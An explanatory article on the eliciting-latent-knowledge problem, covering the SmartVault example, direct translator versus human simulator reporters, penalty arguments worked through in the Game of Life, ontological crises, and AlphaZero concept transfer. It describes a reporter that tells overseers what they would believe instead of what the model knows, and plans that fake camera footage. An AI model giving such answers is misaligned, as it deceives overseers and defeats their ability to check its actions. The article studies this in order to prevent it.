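# When a model's knowledge is costly or impossible to translate into human terms

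## The predictor, the reporter and two models of the same world

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained machine-learning model to report what it has learned about the world, including things the people asking cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

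Most proposed solutions depend on some form of translation. A model trained on large amounts of data builds its own picture of the world, and training doesn't require that picture to use human concepts. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model or person uses to describe the world. Answering honestly requires translating facts from the model's ontology into the human one, which may take substantial resources and in some cases may be impossible to do correctly.

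### The diamond and the camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and combining them well can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The predictor is the central part of that system. It is a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast video looks best by human standards. The owner can follow some of these sequences, such as closing the door and sounding the alarm, but most are too complicated, so the owner can judge only the video.

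Suppose one action sequence keeps the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and feeds the camera a picture of a diamond. The two forecast videos may be identical, so the search has no basis for ranking the first above the second. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on the owner adding sensors faster than the search finds ways around them. A guard sent to look in person is just another sensor, and a capable enough system could incapacitate the guard and forge the guard's report.

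The predictor could hardly forecast the doctored picture so accurately unless its internal state reflected the doctoring. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads this internal state and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

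Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but by their working criteria, the predictor "knows" about the theft, roughly, if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the theft and its predictions are better as a result. Using the word this way implies nothing about awareness.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people can label with confidence. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, and the labellers can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering it attempts. The hope is that a reporter trained to answer correctly in these cases will also answer correctly in cases that nobody can follow.

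### Inference in a small Bayes net

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Together the tables determine the probability of every complete state of the world. Inference means calculating how probable the values of the unobserved variables are, given the values of the observed ones.

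Four variables are enough to model the vault: the action sequence, whether the camera has been compromised, whether the diamond is in the room, and whether the video shows a diamond. The camera and diamond variables both have arrows to the video variable. Both are latent, meaning that a model uses them to explain observations but does not observe them.

For example, suppose the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe and, independently, a 1% chance that the camera is compromised. A working camera shows a diamond only if one is there, and a compromised camera always shows one. If the video shows a diamond, either the diamond is safe (probability 0.9), or it is gone and the camera is compromised (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). The owner's confidence that the diamond is safe is therefore 0.9 / 0.901, or about 99.9%.

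The predictor's net has two further arrows, from the action sequence to the camera and from the action sequence to the diamond. Suppose the plan reads one memory location over and over, which means nothing to the owner but corrupts the camera's software. Given this plan, the predictor's tables assign a 99% probability to a compromised camera and a 5% probability to the diamond surviving. The probability of a reassuring video is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99, or about 99%. Given that video, the predictor's net puts the probability that the diamond is really there at 0.05 / 0.9905, or about 5%, while the owner watching it is almost certain that the diamond is there.

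With four variables, you can do this sum by hand. In a large net, generating an imaginary world from the top down is still easy, but reasoning backwards from an observation to its causes can become prohibitively hard, so a real system would have to approximate it.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The two nets above share their variables, which keeps the arithmetic short but leaves out the main difficulty. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the variables differ. A person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. To fill in the person's variable, a reporter has to search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's categories its location falls under.

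A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. It maps the predictor's own model of the world onto human concepts and answers from the result. A human simulator instead takes only the visible evidence from the predictor (the footage, the actions and the forecast video), works out what a person who saw it would believe, and gives that as its answer. With the numbers above, the direct translator gives the diamond a 5% chance of being in the room, and the human simulator gives it 99.9%.

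Christiano had already put the contrast into symbols in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let *s* be a possible history of the world in human terms, *P* the person's probabilities over such histories, and *O*(*s*) what the cameras would show if *s* happened. Let *s*′, *P*′ and *O*′ be the same things for the machine. For a question *q* and an observation *ω*, the two reporters compute:

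- Human simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*))
- Direct translator: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*)))

The function *c* translates each history in the machine's terms into a history in human terms, and it contains all the difficulty of direct translation. Suppose the machine's model distinguishes a real scene from a faked one that looks the same on camera. Then *c* maps the real scene to "real" and the faked one to "fake". The human simulator in effect also maps the machine's model to the human one, but it does so indirectly, through the video, and it maps both scenes to "real".

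Training does not separate the two reporters, because it uses only questions that people can answer correctly from the evidence. On those questions, what a person would believe is the same as what is true.

| What happened | Could a labeller tell? | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
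| Diamond stolen in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera faked convincingly | No | Yes | No |

Only the last row tells the reporters apart, and it cannot appear in the training data with a correct label. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and we don't know which one gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, will produce. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers.

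### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which the method might go wrong, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter the method ought to produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the argument fails, the builder needs a new method.

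In the opening round, the breaker uses the human simulator to defeat the plan of training on easy cases. In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. An operator who has exploited one software flaw out of a hundred knows which one it was, whereas an observer may check three others and find nothing. The breaker replies with a reporter that searches the human net more thoroughly than the observer did, considering all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still misses any attack that relies on facts outside human understanding. The builder can then bring in AI assistants to widen that understanding. But gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge much more efficiently than any process of explaining them to people, so a gap could remain with any feasible amount of resources.

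In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group where Christiano and Xu worked, ran a contest for outsiders to propose new methods. ARC's *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals and 32 prizes. The human simulator gives the same answer in any two worlds that look alike on video, so one group of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the stories a person would find believable. Its answers vary a great deal but are unrelated to what happened. ARC has since turned mainly to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, though its recent post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still calls telling "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" a real technical problem.

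The breaker's world has to be possible but does not have to be likely, and people object to this more often than to any other feature of the game. No neural network reasons by clean inference in a Bayes net, so they question whether a failure there should count against a method. In *My research methodology*, Christiano answers that powerful models will probably do something like Bayesian updating among much else, and that he has seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy. The game is also practical, because thinking up a story of failure takes far less time than running an experiment, and experiments on today's systems may give little warning about later ones. These seem fair reasons to use the game to find weaknesses, but they do not settle whether a method would fail in practice. A method could depend on some regularity of real networks, such as a tendency to form human-like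 concepts, that the breaker is free to assume away.

The breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a counterexample:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the terms.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question usually concerns something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the situation is a central case of theft or tampering.
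- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

A theft in which the thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake meets all three conditions. If the predictor failed to foresee the theft, however, the third condition is not met, and the mistake is a forecasting error.

### Four ways for direct translation to fail

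If better data fails to separate the two reporters, the builder can examine their internal workings and penalise something the human simulator needs more of. Description length is a natural choice, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people see the world, while the direct translator needs only a map from the predictor's ontology to the human one. But that map may be too long to specify. It can grow with every layer of concepts that separates the two models, while the human simulator stays the same size however complex the predictor becomes, so past some point a penalty on length favours the human simulator.

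The translator may also be too slow to run. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor's net with ten trillion variables, where answering almost any question requires consulting a large number of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required every contest entry to cope with a net of this kind. A translator can be short but slow, as with the rule "check every atom", but length and running time can also grow together. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by three simple rules, in which both grow with the number of cells that make up an object. They regard a penalty on computing time as more promising than one on length, because the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the human simulator may have to solve very hard reasoning problems. They could not show that training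 would contain enough such problems.

Even with unlimited memory and time, people might be unable to single out the correct translator among rivals that fit everything they can check. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being handed the code of a simulation that contains our own world. They think the true match between the code and everyday objects might "click into place" once someone found it, but they wanted a procedure for recognising it and did not have one. Checking that a reporter's answers are consistent with one another across many situations rules out some reporters, but they suspect that some dishonest reporter can always pass such checks. Researchers who study a network's internal workings directly also have to choose between competing interpretations.

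Finally, there may be no definite correct output to find. Everything above assumes that the map *c* exists, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what it should do or why we should expect it to exist. Their second condition keeps the worst of this problem out of the game, since a breaker cannot win on a borderline question such as whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. A deployed system would not have this protection, because its users can ask it anything.

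## When the machine's model is much finer than the human one

A predictor that models a room atom by atom has no variable for "diamond" or "person". To count the people in the room, a direct translator needs a rule for recognising which arrangements of atoms are people. Christiano and colleagues imagine the predictor's physics getting finer in stages, from rigid bodies to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each stage makes the recognition rule longer, while the human simulator stays the same size.

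### What a penalty on length or time selects

A reporter's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that does its job. Its running time is the number of steps that program takes to answer a question. A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, "try every combination" is a very short recipe for opening a safe but a very slow one, while a telephone directory is long but quick to use.

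Either cost can enter training as a penalty. In the sketch code that Christiano and colleagues provide, training minimises

loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ is the weight of the penalty, set to 0.1 in their code. To penalise length, they add up the squares of the reporter's parameters, which is a crude stand-in for the number of bits. To penalise time, they measure how long the reporter takes to answer. Both reporters get every labelled question right, so the first term is zero for each of them, and the one with the smaller penalty wins however small λ is. It is therefore not enough for the direct translator to be cheap. It has to be cheaper than the human simulator.

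One way to help the translator is to train a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator for that question has to recognise only diamonds, while a human simulator still needs the whole human model to interpret the video. But Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on how complicated recognising even one kind of object could be.

### A world made of cells

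To make the comparison precise, an appendix to their report replaces the vault with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. Three rules determine the next step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

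Four live cells in a square never change, because each has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. In a row of three live cells, the two end cells die because each has only one live neighbour, the middle cell survives, and the cells above and below it come alive. The row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back into a row. A five-cell pattern called the glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

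The people in this world cannot see individual cells. They see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They never see the shape of a glider, but they can notice a difference of five moving across their counts. From such evidence they have built up a table of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Collisions between objects |
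| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

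"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for anything people find confusing. D is the glider. The table doesn't show how the cells in any object are arranged, but people can still predict a good deal from it. For example, if a D is at location (4, 10) at time 30, they can work out that it will be at (5, 11) at time 34.

The predictor models the board as cells. It starts with a probability for every complete history of the board that obeys the three rules. It discards the histories whose counts do not match what people have observed, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one. To make a forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories at random and computes the counts. People reason the same way, except that their histories describe moving objects, and they give a low probability to histories in which objects don't behave as expected.

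### The two reporters on the same board

Suppose every question has the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" The direct translator proceeds as follows:

1. Look up the cell pattern for the object.
2. Go through the cell histories that the predictor still considers possible, and find the board at the given time in each.
3. Check whether the pattern is at the given location.
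4. Add up the probabilities of the histories in which it is.

The human simulator takes a longer route:

1. Go through the same cell histories, and compute the counts that people would see in each.
2. Work out which histories of objects a person would infer from those counts, and with what probabilities.
3. Add up the probabilities of the object histories that put the object at the given place and time.
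4. Average the results, giving each cell history its probability as a weight.

For example, suppose two cell histories remain possible. The first, with probability 70%, has a glider at the location. The second, with probability 30%, has a different arrangement of cells that produces the same counts. The direct translator answers 70%. If a person who saw those counts would be 98% sure of a D, the human simulator answers 98%, because the counts are the same in both histories.

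Xu's earlier *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* uses a coarser version. Each count covers a block of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, and people get a new frame only once every 10⁸ steps. Recording every cell in a block takes 10¹⁴ bits, while the count fits into 47 bits. People label the answers after seeing how a region turned out, so a system cannot score well by copying the forecasts they would have made at the time. In Xu's example, it learns the cells and their rules instead.

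People in that world distinguish still life, gliders and "soup", their word for regions that keep churning. Xu imagines them protecting an important glider's path with thick walls of still life. An adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so it looks exactly like still life from outside, and uses the gap to reach the glider. A direct translator would report the soup, while the human simulator would report an intact wall because the counts have not changed.

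### How the two costs grow

Christiano and colleagues assume that most of the steps above take little code. That leaves the list of cell patterns for the translator and the human model of how objects behave for the simulator. A pattern with no regularity takes one bit per cell to describe. The human table grows much more slowly, because a cell count of up to 25 takes 5 bits to write down and a count of up to a million takes only 20.

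The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the appendix. Suppose the entire human model, including the method of inference, takes 100,000 bits, and all five named objects have patterns of the same size.

| Size of each pattern | Bits for one object | Bits for five objects | Bits for the human model | Shorter reporter for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 125 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
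| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | Human simulator |

The advantage reverses when the patterns are about 141 cells across. A reporter that deals with only one object keeps its advantage up to about 316 cells, so narrowing the questions delays the problem but doesn't remove it. The human model might grow beyond 100,000 bits, since AI assistants could teach people more as the predictor grew. But in its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asked entrants to assume that the gap between the two models could be as large as the breaker chose.

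The table may even favor the translator too much, because it counts the whole human model as extra bits for the human simulator. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a system trained on questions about soup and gliders has to learn the human model anyway to understand the questions. It also has to learn the cells to get the answers right. The human simulator then needs only the few extra bits that connect the two models, and a translator could need more than that even with small patterns.

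Christiano questioned this way of counting in the post where he first wrote down the formulas for the two reporters. The machine's model and the map *c* between them largely determine the human model, so a system that stored *c* might not need to store the human model separately. That saving could offset the length of *c*. He thought this was unlikely to be enough to favor the translator. If people arrive at their model by looking for simple explanations, describing that model directly is probably about as short as any other way of specifying it. But he was not very confident in this argument, and nobody has settled the question by working through a detailed case.

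Running time grows in a similar way. To confirm that an object is present, the translator compares every cell in the object's pattern with the board, which takes 25 comparisons for the smallest pattern in the table and a million for the largest. Christiano and colleagues assume that if objects were larger, people's observations would be correspondingly coarser, so the time needed to check a history of objects against the counts would grow more slowly than the number of cells.

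This half of the argument is weaker than the half about length. It assumes that computing the counts takes little computation, although counting the live cells in a block of a million means reading a million cells, just as checking a million-cell pattern does. But the predictor has to compute the counts for its forecast anyway, so the human simulator can use them without extra computation. A more serious difficulty is that the simulator in the appendix goes through every history of objects that a person might consider. The number of such histories does not depend on how many cells an object has, but it could be astronomically large. The translator would still eventually need more computation than the simulator, but unless the simulator could take shortcuts, perhaps only for patterns far larger than any real predictor would contain. The conclusion in the appendix is only that the human simulator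 could need less computation than the translator. That is enough for the breaker, who needs a possible case, but it is little evidence of how common such cases are.

### Shorter ways to pick out a pattern

Some million-cell patterns can be described in far fewer than a million bits. A chequerboard of any size takes one line. Most patterns can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short descriptions than patterns. Fewer than one pattern in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But patterns that glide or flicker are not typical, and a translator might identify them by what they do. "The smallest pattern that reappears one cell away along a diagonal after four steps" identifies the glider without listing its cells, and a similar sentence might identify a much larger object.

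The translator then has to find the pattern that fits the description. A 5 by 5 grid has about 34 million possible patterns, and a laptop can try them all. A 100 by 100 grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. By this measure, trying every 100 by 100 pattern has a complexity of at least 10,000, the same as writing the pattern out directly. A behavioural description reduces the total complexity only if there is a much faster way to search than trying every pattern.

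The "Origin" column of the human table suggests one approach. The translator could run the Life rules on random boards and collect whatever the active regions leave behind. Something with four live cells that turns up on 5% of steps is probably an A, and even an E should appear before long. This would work well for small objects, but a random board will almost never produce a particular arrangement of a million cells.

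Christiano and colleagues discuss the same idea for diamonds. A reporter for a predictor that models quarks could specify that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, then search a family of functions for one that fits what people know about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to single out diamonds, and the rest could be used to check the result. The main obstacle is that a human simulator also fits what people know about diamonds. The family of functions has to exclude the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues do not know whether any simply described family does.

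Other natural requirements have loopholes too. Suppose we require that translating a board and then applying the human rules gives the same result as running the cells forward and then translating. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a translator that translates every board as empty meets this requirement.

A translator can also save bits by checking only part of each pattern. Suppose it stores 100 cells chosen at random from a million-cell pattern. Each cell takes 20 bits to locate and one bit to record as alive or dead, for a total of 2,100 bits, far below the 100,000 assumed for the human model. If live and dead cells were equally common, a random board would match all 100 with a probability of about one in 10³⁰. So the appendix overstates how many bits the translator needs to tell an object apart from ordinary clutter. But a forger needs to get only those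 100 cells right, and a search that selects plans by the reporter's answers will tend to find such forgeries. The argument that descriptions must grow with the pattern is therefore most convincing when the reporter has to withstand deliberate imitation, as it does in the vault.

### Ten trillion nodes

Going by the arithmetic, a translator may not be hopelessly slow on the earlier net of ten trillion (10¹³) variables, or nodes.

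Suppose that the predictor spends 100 operations on each node, or 10¹⁵ in all, and that the translator reads every node once and does one operation with each. The translator then needs 10¹³ operations, 1% of what the forecast takes. More generally, the predictor has to compute a node before anything can read it, so reading every node once should take no more operations than computing them all. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to run in about the same time as the predictor would without a reporter, and this translator easily meets that standard.

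Even if we have enough compute to run the translator, training may still select the human simulator. If the simulator needs only 10⁹ operations, a penalty on the reporter's running time is ten thousand times larger for the translator. A large net mainly makes training less likely to select the translator, and is less of an obstacle to running it.

The translator could also need too much computation, for two reasons. If it rereads the whole net for each of a thousand questions, it needs 10¹⁶ operations, ten times as many as the forecast. It can avoid this by filling in the human variables once and answering every question from the result. Some translation rules may also need more than one pass. Comparing every pair of nodes, for example, would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 1,600 years on the same machine.

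The translator's advantage is that it can reuse the predictor's inference. This shortens its description by at most the length of the human model's description, which is fixed. The saving in time has no such limit, because a hard enough inference problem could take the human simulator arbitrarily long.

Suitable training questions are hard to find. The predictor must have already solved them, people must be able to label them correctly, and someone reasoning from the video must be able to answer them only with great effort. Encrypted messages fail the first requirement. The person who encrypted a message can label the answer, but the predictor cannot break the code, so both reporters fail. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asked entrants to assume that human questioners could not think of suitable questions, but left open the possibility that the algorithm's designer might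 find a trick for generating them.

### A huge net with a short description

A net of 10¹³ nodes can have a short description. Suppose it models the Game of Life, with one node for each cell at each step. A cell's state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours at the previous step. These nine nodes have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of values, so a 512-bit table is enough to determine the cell's next state. Every node uses the same table. If each needed its own, the tables would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits. Physical laws are compact in the same way, since a few equations apply to every atom in a building.

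Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters that work with many predictors, a proposal that works best when the predictor is long. They compare a direct translator to a dictionary for one particular predictor. If the translator decides whether there is a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, rearranging the predictor's nodes turns its answers into gibberish. A human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it works with almost any predictor. Because a translator's parameters contain a lot of information about the predictor, they could also be used to shorten the predictor's description. If the saving were large enough, the predictor and the direct translator together might take fewer bits than the predictor and the human simulator.

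With a predictor of 512 bits, there are at most 512 bits to save, and the translator may need millions. The breaker can also make the human simulator just as dependent on one particular predictor. The modified simulator memorises what that predictor should look like, makes a spot check before each answer, and outputs nonsense if anything is different. When the predictor is short, memorising it takes very few bits. The Alignment Research Center therefore told contest entrants to expect a translator that is long to describe and slow to run, together with a predictor whose net is enormous but simpler to describe than the human one.

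Besides the rules, a predictor needs a description of which starting conditions are likely. In the real world, rooms often contain atoms arranged as people, so that description has to include everything the predictor has learned about human psychology, which would not fit in a 512-bit table. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the proposal work, though they do not consider the question completely settled. They argue that both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both are equally good at shortening the human part of the predictor. The translator is longer, so it would have to make up the difference by shortening the other parts. A predictor might also start from simpler conditions and let people evolve.

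### Where the example stops working

The physical example cannot be extended forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. There may be no layer below fields, and a rule for recognising people in terms of fields has a finite length. If the human model is longer than that rule, the penalty on length favours the translator after all. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this about their example, but add that other kinds of mismatch might not have such a limit.

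They also think real systems are unlikely to differ from us mainly by having a finer model of physics. If one did, they would expect human science to keep up unusually well, especially by tracking how the new structures produce the familiar ones. They would also expect a suitable penalty to pick out the correct translation fairly easily.

The Game of Life is also an easy case because influence travels at most one cell per step, so the state of a cell four steps from now depends only on the 9 by 9 block around it. A reporter could answer many questions from a small, fixed part of the board, and several contest entries relied on something similar. In its account of the results, the Alignment Research Center objects that other predictors may not keep information in fixed places. A predictor might store a list of claims in some internal language, and the location of a given fact could depend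 on what else the predictor had detected first.

Even a correct translation can be hard to believe. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes people who have no concept of a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders indefinitely. They classify it as soup, which in their experience occasionally emits a glider. A direct translator would tell them that a billion gliders are about to come out of that soup. This is extremely unlikely under their own model, so a training method that rewarded plausible answers would penalise the translator for a correct answer.

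## When the machine's concepts have no human counterpart

Diamonds consist of atoms, so a rule for recognising diamonds among atoms exists, though it may be very long. Christiano and colleagues worry more about predictors whose concepts are not smaller parts of human concepts.

The machine's concepts might describe the world on a larger scale than human ones. A predictor could make long-range forecasts about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what individuals want or believe. Suppose it forecasts a bank run using variables for the mood of the town and the speed of a rumour, but has no variable for whether a depositor called Alice thinks the bank is sound. It can still forecast that Alice will tell an interviewer her money is safe. A human simulator would conclude from the interview that Alice believes this, while a direct translator would have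 to work out her belief from variables that describe the whole town.

Christiano and colleagues think it is possible to get from such principles to individual people, but that training might instead produce the human simulator. The example also may not meet their conditions for a counterexample. If nothing in the predictor's computation tracks Alice's belief, the predictor arguably doesn't know what she believes, and a wrong answer about her is ignorance rather than dishonesty.

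They worry most by far about a "messy" mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not look like concepts at all. They only sketch what this might involve. Heuristics about how to think could be mixed with beliefs about the world. For example, a single internal quantity might mean both "this camera is probably faulty" and "spend less computation on its footage", so no variable represents only the belief. Or the predictor might reason directly from many correlations that capture real regularities but aren't organized into a hierarchy of parts and wholes. It could link a flicker on one camera to the next frame on another without representing a thief.

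The sketches are vague partly because people have no good language for describing the models they fear. The nearest real example in 2021 was the large language model, in which researchers recognised some structures but not many others. Christiano and colleagues thought these models might use mostly human concepts, but also that some of the models' reasoning might have no short explanation, and that the models might become harder to understand as they became more capable than people. They did not think anyone knew enough to be confident either way.

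### How "diamond" can drop out of the best model

The loss of a familiar concept comes up in the builder's game after the breaker's objection that gradient descent may learn some things more cheaply than people can. The builder then lets people borrow what gradient descent finds, through a method called imitative generalisation:

1. Consider the possible changes to the human Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting each change.
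3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

People then adopt the winning change, operate the vault and label the results. The builder hopes the new net will add, for example, an account of how transistors fail, without changing "diamond" or "robber". People could then recognise an attack on the camera's circuits and label it correctly.

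The breaker replies that the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the video very well, but it is unclear how they could label anything else. Alternatively, the net may keep the old names but change their meanings, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. For example, the "diamond" node could come to mean "something that will look like a diamond on camera", which is more useful for predicting the video because it also covers good fakes. Only the penalty on improbable changes discourages this change in meaning, and a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh it. People would then label a convincing fake as a diamond and think they were still answering the original question.

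### Goals that depend on an outdated ontology

Researchers had met the same problem earlier when thinking about an AI system's goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) defined an ontological crisis as what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal may not be well defined in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it needs a new way to tell whether it has succeeded.

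The proposed remedy is a function *φ* that maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. If *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of *U* over that distribution. To choose *φ*, de Blanc pairs it with a second function that translates in the other direction, and looks for a pair that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about two things:

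- **The effects of actions.** Translating a state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly.
- **Observations.** A state and its translation should produce the same sensor readings.

In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old interior positions, so the agent still aims for the right-hand end. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

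The requirement about observations rules out translating every state as empty. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it also favours the human simulator's mistake. If the diamond is gone but doctored sensors show it in place, the translation that fits the old model best is "the diamond is in place".

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the related problem of specifying a system that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. In a companion article, LessWrong's *ontology identification*, the designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they allow the system to consider only universes made of classical atoms. The system therefore cannot explain the results of quantum experiments by concluding that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation left to it is a giant computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what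 the system's camera shows. The system then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

We would want the system to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, but the article gives no general rule that would lead it to do so. Even a sensible redefinition raises new questions, such as whether carbon-14, with two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon.

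The same article predicts that the machine's concepts would diverge from ours long before it discovered any new physics. A system with limited computing power would use a model of wings for aerodynamics and a model of atoms for chemistry, rather than simulate a whole aeroplane atom by atom. It would therefore probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds before it learned anything new about what they are made of. This is a reason to agree with Christiano and colleagues that a deep mismatch in physics is unlikely to be the main problem.

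### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not have.

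"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, the researchers compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers in a position with a worse line that its search also considered. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same depth in the preferred and worse lines, *v* must satisfy *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every depth. They look for a sparse *v*, meaning one with mostly zero entries. To concentrate on ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they use positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move.

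Two filters then reduce the list. The first tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. It trains on some of these positions and is then tested on others. In the results Schut and colleagues show, students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

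The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones, regardless of how many directions were used. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

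Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
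|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. It is unclear how much of the gain came from learning the concepts, because the later puzzles may have been easier and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A control group of grandmasters studying random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations, but the study had only the four players. Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

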